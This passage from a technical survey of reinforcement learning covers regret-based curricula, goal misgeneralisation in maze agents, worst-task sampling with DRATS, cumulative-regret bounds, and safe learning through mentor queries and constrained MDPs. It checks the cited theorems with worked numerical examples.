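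They also built a new teacher, DEGen, which creates each part of a maze only when the student first sees it. The teacher can then tell more easily which of its choices caused trouble. DEGen with MNA did best on the key mazes, with a substantial lead when the training mazes grew from 13×13 to 17×17 and 21×21 cells. But it took about four times as long to train as the buffer methods, and early in training it did no better than they did on the plain mazes.

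In *TRACED*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2025) keep PVL and add a second term that measures how badly a learned model predicts the next state. They argue that PVL covers only errors in the value estimate, while regret also depends on whether the agent understands where its actions lead. Their scores also favour a task if practising it seems to help the agent with other tasks, judged by how much the estimated difficulty of those tasks falls afterwards.

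After 10,000 training updates, TRACED's average success rate on 12 new mazes was 22% higher than ACCEL's in relative terms, and its training took about 6% longer. On much larger 51×51 mazes, TRACED solved 27% and ACCEL, with twice as many updates, solved 20%, but the reported uncertainties were above 20 percentage points for both.

The results for individual tasks say more about the worst case. On the mazes, adding the prediction term raised the average success rate from 0.60 to 0.70, but the rate on the worst maze rose only from 0.40 to 0.42. On six kinds of terrain for a simulated two-legged walker, where a perfect run scores about 300, the comparison with ACCEL looks like this:

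| Terrain | ACCEL | TRACED |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 282 | 294 |
| Roughness | 162 | 193 |
| Hardcore | 38 | 87 |
| Stairs | −39 | −29 |
| Pit gap | −65 | −39 |
| Stump | −79 | 34 |

The worst score improved from −79 to −39, but at that score the walker still fails on its hardest terrain. The scores are averages over five training runs, and the standard error for the stump terrain is 55 points.

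The prediction term would keep favouring the lottery, because a random task stays unpredictable however well the student plays it. When Cho and colleagues gave the term 100 times its normal weight, the average success rate on the mazes fell to 0.07. The term may therefore work better as a small correction than as a measure of regret.

### Learning the wrong goal

Training on average value can cause goal misgeneralisation, where a policy is competent but pursues the wrong goal. Suppose a mouse is trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. A mouse that always runs to that corner does almost perfectly in training, but it still runs there when the cheese is elsewhere.

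Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare average value with minimax regret in this setting, assuming that the policy observes its task and that returns lie between 0 and 1. A task is "distinguishing" if some policy that is optimal for the tempting goal falls more than $C$ short of the best value for the true goal. Such tasks make up a small share $\alpha$ of training and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment. In the remaining tasks, any policy that is optimal for the tempting goal is also optimal for the true one.

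Their first theorem concerns training that gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best average value. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, some policy meets this standard and still pursues the tempting goal perfectly in deployment, where it falls short of the best average value by more than $\beta C$. The proof constructs a policy that pursues the tempting goal everywhere. This policy loses at most 1 in a share $\alpha$ of the training tasks and nothing in the rest, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$.

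They prove in their second theorem that every policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the best average value in deployment, whatever the mixture of tasks. Since the policy sees its task, the minimax regret is zero, so the policy's regret is at most $\varepsilon$ in every task and therefore on average. If the teacher only finds tasks whose regret is within $\eta$ of the highest, the bound becomes $\varepsilon+\eta$.

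The same $\varepsilon$ is a much stronger requirement for worst-case regret than for average value, so the comparison is uneven. If 1% of the training mazes have the cheese away from the corner, the corner-running mouse has an average regret of up to 0.01 and may have a worst-case regret of 1. Training on average value would also rule this mouse out if the training got close enough to the optimum. So the theorems show that minimax regret is the safer target, but they don't show that anyone can reach it.

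Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this with three kinds of maze. They varied the share of distinguishing tasks in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested each policy on 256 new distinguishing mazes.

| Maze | True goal | Tempting goal | Share at which domain randomisation worked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
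| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests with keys | Collect keys | About 10% |

In Keys and Chests, the usual training mazes have 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key is useful. The test mazes have 10 keys and 3 chests, and a misgeneralising agent wastes time collecting keys it doesn't need.

The experiments tested PLR and ACCEL with two estimates of regret. One takes the highest return ever achieved in the maze and subtracts the policy's current average. The other uses a graph algorithm to compute the best possible return exactly, which is feasible only because the mazes are simple. In Cheese in the Corner, both methods generalised correctly under either estimate when 1% of the mazes were distinguishing. ACCEL with the exact calculation was robust in all three environments at every positive share of distinguishing mazes tested, even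 0.001%.

The main failure came in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with the estimate based on past returns did worse than plain domain randomisation. With only three chests in a maze, the agent rarely opens many by chance, so the highest recorded return stays low and the maze appears to offer little room for improvement, as happened with maze A. ACCEL's edits seem to have made the problem worse by filling the buffer with more tasks chosen on the same faulty score.

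The methods also depend on what the generator can produce. With no distinguishing mazes in training, PLR had none to replay, and the edits in the main ACCEL experiments couldn't create any. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that could move the cheese away from the corner, ACCEL prevented misgeneralisation even when training started with none of these mazes. The methods assume, too, that the designer's reward function is correct in these rare mazes. If it is wrong there, a teacher that selects them more often will train the wrong behaviour more thoroughly.

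Some of the mazes have no path to the cheese, so every policy has a worst value of zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that a policy trained to maximise its worst value can misgeneralise for this reason. Impossible mazes don't affect worst-case regret, as with the two-hole grid earlier.

### Choosing among a fixed list of tasks

When the designer already has a list of tasks, the teacher only has to decide how often to use each one. Corrado and colleagues do this with an algorithm called Distributionally Robust Adaptive Task Sampling (DRATS). The policy sees a task label, and the algorithm concentrates on tasks that are furthest from being solved. For each task $i$ it uses a reference return $J_i^{\text{ref}}$ and the policy's current return $J_i$, and defines the return gap

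$$g_i=\max\{J_i^{\text{ref}}-J_i,\;0\}.$$

In the experiments, this gap is normalised in the same way as regret, with the return of a random policy as the low reference value.

Practising only the task with the largest gap would be inefficient. The choice would jump from task to task, related tasks would improve only by luck, and gaps on neglected tasks would become hard to estimate. DRATS therefore penalises sampling probabilities that move far from uniform. The best probabilities under this penalty are a softmax of the gaps:

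$$q_i=\frac{e^{\eta g_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta g_j}}$$

With gaps of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and $\eta=4$, the three tasks get 9%, 21% and 70% of the practice. With $\eta=8$ they get 2%, 8% and 90%. As $\eta$ grows, the worst task's share approaches 100%, and the probabilities act as an adversary's prior over tasks. After each batch of training, the algorithm moves its current probabilities partway towards the newly computed ones and keeps each above a small minimum.

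The convergence theorem bounds each task's gap averaged over $T$ rounds of training, where $\theta_t$ stands for the network's parameters in round $t$:

$$\max_i\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}g_i(\theta_t)\;\le\;\min_\theta\max_i g_i(\theta)+\varepsilon\qquad\text{once}\qquad T\ge\frac{4\,(G\sqrt{2\ln k}+C)^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $k$ is the number of tasks, and $G$ is about 2 when gaps lie between 0 and 1. The constant $C$ comes from assuming that, for any sequence of sampling probabilities, the learner's total weighted gap over $T$ rounds is at most $C\sqrt T$ larger than that of the best fixed network.

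Much depends on this assumption. Corrado and colleagues say that online gradient descent satisfies it, and that REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, is equivalent to online gradient descent. But the standard guarantee for online gradient descent requires a convex loss, and the return of a neural-network policy is not a concave function of its parameters. A network that gets stuck on one task would violate the assumption. Most of the experiments also use PPO rather than REINFORCE.

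The theorem doesn't cover the final network either. If training alternated between a network that solves only task 1 and one that solves only task 2, each task's average gap would be 1/2, but every individual network would have a worst gap of 1. A designer could instead save all the networks and pick one at random before each run, which does satisfy the bound. If the network has enough capacity to reach every reference, at least one saved network also has a worst gap of at most $k\varepsilon$. With $k=50$ tasks and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this limit is 0.5.

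The theorem also requires far more rounds than DRATS needed in practice. For 10 tasks and $\varepsilon=0.1$, it requires more than 7,500 rounds and sets $\eta$ to 46. In the main experiment with 10 tasks, $\eta$ was 8, and DRATS overtook uniform sampling's final results on the three hardest tasks after about 60 rounds. The evidence that DRATS works therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

Those experiments use MetaWorld, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, in versions with 10 tasks (MT10) and 50 tasks (MT50). DRATS had the highest average return on both. Its lead came from the worst tasks, not from further gains on easy ones, as Corrado and colleagues show by plotting the final return on every task from best to worst. On MT10, the differences were mostly in picking and placing an object, pushing one and inserting a peg. On MT50, DRATS gave hard tasks such as disassembly two to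 three times as much practice as the other methods and reached significantly higher returns on them.

Two rival methods favour tasks where returns are changing fast or where the value estimates are poor. They spent their early practice on easy tasks such as opening a window, and on MT50 they did no better than uniform sampling. Like DRATS, another method practises the hardest tasks first, but it drops each task once performance passes a threshold. The robot then forgot the task and had to relearn it. In a separate test with six simulated robots, only DRATS learned to control both of the hardest ones.

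Collecting more data on hard tasks also worked better than weighting them more heavily. In a small grid world with four tasks, a version that sampled uniformly and multiplied each task's returns by $q_i$ learned more slowly than ordinary uniform training. The hardest task needed about four times as much data as the easiest for an equally accurate gradient, and increasing a task's weight doesn't add data.

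### How a low reference hides regret

Too low a reference understates a task's regret, as with the specialist policy in the earlier example. It also makes DRATS train on that task less. The example below uses the highest return seen so far as the reference, and a random policy gets a return of 0 in both tasks.

| Task | Current return | Highest return seen | Best attainable | Gap from highest seen | Gap from best attainable |
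| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Making progress | 3,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Stuck | 500 | 550 | 4,000 | 0.09 | 0.88 |

With $\eta=8$, the stuck task should get 99% of the practice, but it gets only 22%. The error also sustains itself, because less practice makes the agent less likely to find the better return that would correct the reference.

For MetaWorld, Corrado and colleagues avoid this by starting every reference at 5,000, the largest return the reward scale allows. Once the agent succeeds at a task more than half the time, they switch that task's reference to the highest return seen. Keeping the reference at 5,000 would cause the opposite error. On one button-pressing task, most methods level off at about 3,700, so that reference would leave a gap of about 0.26 however long the agent practised.

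This solution only works for tasks with a clear definition of success. The six simulated robot tasks have none, so their reference was the highest return seen, which carries the same risk as in the table.

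## Regret and hazards while the agent is still learning

The methods in the previous section train in a simulator, where failures are harmless and only the final policy matters. When an agent learns by acting in the real task, the mistakes it makes while learning matter too.

### Cumulative regret and its worst case

Let $\pi_k$ be the policy that the learner uses in episode $k$. Its cumulative regret over $K$ episodes of task $M$ is

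$$\mathrm{Reg}(M,K)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(V^*(M)-V(M,\pi_k)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The worst case is the largest value of this sum over a class of tasks. *Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Russo, 2019) uses the class of all MDPs with $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps per episode and rewards between 0 and 1. A learner can do better on this class than any fixed policy because it can adapt to its task.

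Russo studies an algorithm that adds random noise to the rewards it has observed, works out the best policy for the noisy data, follows it for one episode and repeats. He proves that its worst-case cumulative regret is at most

$$\tilde O\bigl(H^3S^{3/2}\sqrt{AK}\bigr),$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. Since the total grows like $\sqrt K$, the average regret per episode shrinks like $1/\sqrt K$, and halving it takes four times as many episodes. If we stop after $K$ episodes and keep one of the $K$ policies, chosen at random, its expected regret in that task equals this average. The bound gives no guarantee for any particular episode.

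The square root comes from actions that are hard to tell apart. Suppose two actions differ in value by $\Delta$. Finding out which is better takes about $1/\Delta^2$ tries, and each wrong try adds $\Delta$ to the regret, so the total regret is about $1/\Delta$. If $\Delta$ is too small to detect in $K$ episodes, the regret is at most $\Delta K$. The worst case is $\Delta=1/\sqrt K$, where both expressions equal $\sqrt K$.

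These bounds can take many episodes to become informative. With 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, Russo's bound is about $200{,}000\sqrt K$, ignoring hidden factors. Regret can never exceed $10K$, so the bound is uninformative until $K$ passes 400 million. Russo notes that tighter bounds exist. One of them, for the Strong-Euler algorithm, is $H\sqrt{SAK}+H^4S^2A$, which becomes informative after about 2 million episodes. Learning is much faster when the best action is clearly better than the others, because regret then grows only with the logarithm of $K$.

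### Learning similar tasks together

Suppose there are $M$ labelled tasks and the agent plays $K$ episodes of each. If it learns them separately, the leading term of its total regret is $MH\sqrt{SAK}$. Zhang and Wang (2021), in *Provably Efficient Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Model Transfer*, ask how much the agent can reduce this regret by sharing data between tasks. They assume that, for every state and action, the expected rewards in any two tasks differ by at most $\epsilon$ and the transition probabilities differ by at most $\epsilon/H$, summed over next states.

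The Multi-task-Euler algorithm estimates the value of each action in two ways. The first estimate uses only data from the task itself, so it is unbiased but noisy. The second uses data from all the tasks, so it is less noisy but may be slightly biased for this task. Each estimate gives a range for the true value, and the algorithm picks the action for which the overlap of the two ranges has the highest upper end. The guarantee is never worse than for learning each task separately, because the algorithm always uses the task's own data.

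Sharing helps with "subpar" actions. An action in a given state is subpar if, in at least one task, it is worse than the best action by more than $96H\epsilon$. The tasks are so similar that such an action can't be the best in any of them. If $N$ of the $SA$ state-action pairs are subpar, the total regret is at most

$$\tilde O\Bigl(MH\sqrt{(SA-N)K}\;+\;H\sqrt{MNK}\;+\;MH^4S^2A\Bigr).$$

The first term covers actions that could be the best in some task. The agent has to explore these separately in each task, so the regret is proportional to $M$. The second covers the subpar actions, where exploration is shared across tasks and the regret grows only with $\sqrt M$. The third is the start-up regret, which doesn't depend on $K$.

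With 100 tasks, 20 states and 5 actions, at most 80 of the 100 state-action pairs can be subpar, because every state has at least one optimal action. In that best case, the two leading terms add up to about $537H\sqrt K$, compared with $1000H\sqrt K$ for separate learning. Sharing can't reduce the leading term of the bound by more than a factor of $\sqrt A$, no matter how many tasks there are.

The condition for any saving is also strict. No action can be worse than the best by more than $H$, so no action counts as subpar unless $\epsilon$ is below 1/96. Zhang and Wang conjecture that a looser condition would be enough when episodes are long. For short episodes, they also prove a lower bound that nearly matches the upper bound, so a better algorithm couldn't save much more. The algorithm needs to know $\epsilon$ in advance, and they consider this a major obstacle to using it.

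The bound on total regret over tasks also limits regret in the worst task. Regret in a task is never negative, so the average regret per episode in the worst task is at most the total divided by $K$. This limit is weak when there are many tasks, because it allows all the regret to fall on a single task.

Other results assume that tasks share useful features, rather than that the tasks are close to each other. *Towards Understanding the Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning in Decision Process* (Lu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) gives a regret bound for an agent that learns the features once for all tasks and learns separate weights on them for each task. If the features describe the values only approximately, the bound has another term that grows in proportion to the number of episodes. *Provable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Guo and Moothedath, 2026) also gives a bound that is linear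 in the number of episodes. Its agent explores first and then uses a fixed policy for each task, so any remaining error recurs in every episode. Its definition of regret excludes the exploration.

### Unlabelled tasks in any order

The agent may instead face a new, unlabelled task in every episode. Nguyen and Mehta (2023), in *Adversarial Online Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a medical system whose patients arrive in arbitrary order, each with one of several unknown variants of a virus. In their model, an adversary picks each episode's task from a fixed set of $M$ tasks. They prove that for some sets, every learner has an expected cumulative regret of at least order

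$$K\sqrt{DSAH}.$$

Here $D$ is the diameter, the largest expected number of steps the agent needs to get from one state to another using the quickest policy. The regret is linear in $K$, so the average regret per episode never falls.

For example, suppose a room has ten levers, only one of which gives a reward, and the adversary picks that lever at random before each episode. The agent pulls 4.5 wrong levers on average before it finds the right one. Experience doesn't help, because even an agent that knows all ten tasks perfectly doesn't know which one it is in. In Nguyen and Mehta's construction, the right action is only slightly more likely to work than the others, so the search takes much longer.

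In the grid world with the "look" action, the loss from looking first (0.139 with $\gamma=0.9$) likewise recurs in every episode. If the hole moves at random before each of 1,000 episodes, any learner's expected total loss is at least about 139.

Nguyen and Mehta show that a learner can do better if the tasks are easy enough to tell apart. They call a set of tasks $\lambda$-separable if, for every two tasks, some action in some state has transition probabilities that differ by at least $\lambda$ in total. Their algorithm starts each episode by testing actions until it has rough estimates of the transitions. It then compares these estimates with those from earlier episodes and groups the episode with any that match. For the rest of the episode, it runs an ordinary learning algorithm on that group's data.

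Leaving out factors for the number of states, the number of actions and the episode length, the regret is at most

$$\tilde O\Bigl(\frac{K}{\lambda^2}+\sqrt{MK}\Bigr).$$

The second term is what we would expect with labelled tasks. If each of the $M$ tasks comes up $K/M$ times, the total is about $M\sqrt{K/M}=\sqrt{MK}$. The first term is the regret from identifying the task, which the agent has to do in every episode, so the total is still linear in $K$. But identification takes a fixed amount of testing, while the regret from learning each task afresh grows with $\sqrt H$, so the improvement is large for long episodes.

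An agent needs some experience to identify its task, whatever method it uses. Nguyen and Mehta construct sets of tasks in which any method that observes fewer than $SA/(180\lambda^2)$ transitions has at least one task that it fails to identify at least half the time. With 20 states, 20 actions and $\lambda=0.1$, this threshold is about 222 transitions.

They also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. Otherwise the adversary could start it in a state where it can never reach the actions that distinguish the tasks. This assumption rules out every hazard state that the agent can't leave.

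### Why a permanent trap breaks these guarantees

The single-task bounds above allow such states but assume the agent is reset after each episode, which limits the damage. With 10 steps per episode, a cumulative regret of $100\sqrt K$ still allows the agent to lose all its reward in 1,000 of the first 10,000 episodes. If a failure wrecks a real robot, resetting it for another episode may be impossible.

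Without resets, no learner can guarantee a low average regret. Suppose an agent stands in front of two doors and will act for $T$ steps. In one world, the left door leads to a room with a reward of 1 per step and the right door to a room with no reward. In the other world, the rooms are swapped. The agent can't leave either room. If it opens the left door first with probability $p$, its regrets in the two worlds are

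$$(1-p)(T-1)\qquad\text{and}\qquad p\,(T-1).$$

The regrets in the two worlds add up to $T-1$, so the regret is at least $(T-1)/2$ in one of them, which is 500 for 1,001 steps. Doubling the number of steps roughly doubles this bound, so the average regret per step doesn't shrink over time.

Waiting doesn't help either. The agent sees the same things in both worlds until it opens a door, so $p$ is the same in both however long it waits, and it earns nothing in the meantime. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They conclude that every useful guarantee requires assuming that the agent can recover from its errors, knows enough beforehand to avoid the trap, or can get help.

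Some researchers avoid the problem by comparing the agent only with the best policy from its current state. An agent behind the wrong door then has no further regret, because every action there is equally bad. Plaut and colleagues object that this ignores the error that matters, since driving well after a crash doesn't make up for it.

### Asking a mentor

Their own solution is to let the agent ask for help. The agent acts for $T$ steps without resets, knows nothing about the environment and never observes its rewards. At any step it may query a mentor, who shows what she would do in the agent's current state. Regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same state. The agent should have low average regret and query the mentor less and less often.

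The result relies on three main assumptions:

- Advice carries over to similar states. If the agent does in one state what the mentor would do in another, the probabilities of what happens next differ from those under the mentor's own choice by at most $L$ times the distance between the two states.
- The mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Depending on how one measures simplicity, the next state may also have to be somewhat unpredictable.
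- The agent observes the full state and can compute how far it is from states where it asked for help.

At each step, the algorithm works as follows:

1. A predictor, trained on some of the mentor's earlier answers, proposes an action.
2. The agent checks whether it has asked for help in a state within distance $\varepsilon$ of this one, with the mentor taking the proposed action.
3. If not, it queries the mentor and copies her.
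4. If so, it takes the proposed action. It still queries occasionally, at random, to keep training the predictor.

In front of the two doors, the agent has no similar state to rely on, so it asks and follows the mentor through the right door.

Plaut and colleagues prove that, up to logarithms and constants, both the regret and the number of queries are at most

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions that describe a state. To see where this comes from, set $\varepsilon=T^{-1/(n+1)}$. When the agent wrongly acts alone, the mentor has taken the same action nearby, so the mistake adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the chance of a catastrophe. With enough random queries, the predictor makes only about $T^{1/(2n+2)}$ mistakes. The total added risk is therefore about

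$$L\,T^{-1/(n+1)}\,T^{1/(2n+2)}=L\,T^{-1/(2n+2)},$$

which approaches zero as $T$ grows. A catastrophe costs at most $T$ in reward, and multiplying the risk by $T$ gives the bound.

The exponent is below 1, so the average regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help both approach zero, but very slowly when states have many dimensions. The table gives this share, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

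| Dimensions | Share of steps with a query, for $T=1{,}000{,}000$ | $T$ at which the share falls to 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3% | $10^{8}$ |
| 2 | 10% | $10^{12}$ |
| 5 | 32% | $10^{24}$ |
| 10 | 53% | $10^{44}$ |

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest that starting with recorded demonstrations could reduce the number of queries considerably. They also point out that computing distances perfectly amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has yet built.

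The guarantee also only compares the agent with its mentor, so if she walks into the trap, the agent can follow her and still have no regret. For the method to work across tasks, the state also has to include whatever distinguishes them. If the hole in the grid world moved between runs and nothing in the state showed this, the agent would recognise the starting cell, rely on the advice it got earlier and fall.

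In an earlier approach, delegative reinforcement learning (Kosoy, 2019), the agent tries to match the best attainable reward instead of the mentor's. The agent keeps a list of possible environments, each with an assumption about how an advisor would behave in it. It acts alone only if the advisor might have taken the same action in every environment still on the list. Otherwise it lets the advisor act and uses what happens to shorten the list.

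According to Plaut and colleagues, this works if the advisor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. Suppose one of three doors hides a trap, and the other two lead to rooms that the agent can leave, with rewards of 0.5 and 1. The advisor opens the door to the better room 10% of the time and the other safe door the rest of the time. After 44 delegations, there is a 99% chance that the agent has seen the advisor open both safe doors. It can then go to the better room every time, although the advisor rarely does.

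This result is stronger than matching the mentor, but it requires an advisor who never takes an unsafe action. It also requires finitely many states and environments, and the regret bound grows in proportion to the number of states. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states, which matters if the agent never sees exactly the same state twice.

### Limiting violations instead

Research on constrained MDPs offers a different guarantee, in which the agent may break a safety limit while learning but the total violation has a bound. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, set a limit $\tau$ on the expected cost $c_h(s,a)$ of every individual action and add up the excesses:

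$$\mathrm{Viol}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max\bigl\{0,\;c_h(s_h^k,a_h^k)-\tau\bigr\}$$

Low costs can't cancel high ones. With a limit of 0.5, two actions that cost 0.9 and 0.1 produce a violation of 0.4, although their average cost equals the limit.

The algorithm doesn't need to know a safe policy in advance, as long as one exists. It treats every action as possibly safe until the data show otherwise, and plans optimistically with the actions that remain. The total violation is at most

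$$\tilde O\bigl(H\sqrt{SAK}+S^2AH^2\bigr),$$

and its regret, measured against the best safe policy, also grows no faster than $\sqrt K$. With 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, the violation bound is about $100\sqrt K+200{,}000$. It therefore permits unlimited violations for roughly the first 20,000 episodes. After a million episodes, it allows an average excess of 0.03 per step. If every unsafe action exceeds the limit by at least some fixed margin, the total grows much more slowly, like a power of the logarithm of $K$.

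An agent of this kind learns which actions are unsafe by trying them. Suppose an action causes a crash 2% of the time and the limit is 1%. Even with the exact Clopper–Pearson bound, the agent needs around 800 tries to show with 99% confidence that the action exceeds the limit, and about 16 of those tries end in a crash.

With the algorithm in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), every policy the agent runs satisfies the constraints with high probability, provided that the agent starts with a policy it knows to be strictly safe, meaning that its expected cost is below the limit. The gap between that cost and the limit leaves room to explore. If the known policy has a 0.2% chance of entering a hazard per episode and the limit is 1%, the agent could run an unknown policy in 0.8% of episodes, chosen at random, and still meet the limit. The algorithm uses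 this room more efficiently by combining optimistic estimates of reward with pessimistic estimates of cost. If the agent doesn't know a strictly safe policy, it first has to learn one, and the total violation during this phase stays below a constant, however long the agent runs afterwards.

Although Li and colleagues present their method as a way to balance several objectives, it can also come close to minimax regret. Their agent has one environment with $m$ reward functions, and it minimises

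$$\mu\log\sum_{i=1}^{m}\exp\Bigl(\frac{\lambda_i\,(V_i^*+\iota-V_i(\pi))}{\mu}\Bigr).$$

Here $V_i^*$ is the best value that a safe policy attains under reward function $i$, the weights $\lambda_i$ set the relative importance of the objectives, and $\iota$ and $\mu$ are small positive constants. If every weight is $1/m$ and $\mu$ is tiny, this expression is almost the worst-case regret divided by $m$, plus a constant. A policy that minimises it has a worst-case regret within $m\mu\ln m$ of the smallest possible among safe policies. For two reward functions and $\mu=0.01$, that gap is at most 0.014. The error from learning shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ episodes. So when tasks differ only in their rewards, an agent can learn a policy with nearly minimax regret without breaking its safety limits while learning.

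However, an agent can have "zero violation" and still encounter hazards. A strictly safe policy's cost must be below the limit, so the limit must be above zero. If the limit allows a 1% chance of a hazard per episode, a million episodes could include 10,000 hazards without any violation.

These guarantees are acceptable for hazards whose harm adds up but is recoverable, such as an overheated motor or an exceeded energy budget. They may also suit a company that tests a fleet of cheap drones. The company can replace a drone destroyed in a crash, so a bound on the total loss is useful.

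If a hazard would kill a patient or destroy the only spacecraft, the agent must avoid it entirely from the first step. Confining violations to an initial phase isn't enough, because the disaster can happen during that phase. An agent can meet this requirement only if it already knows which actions are safe or can ask someone who does.
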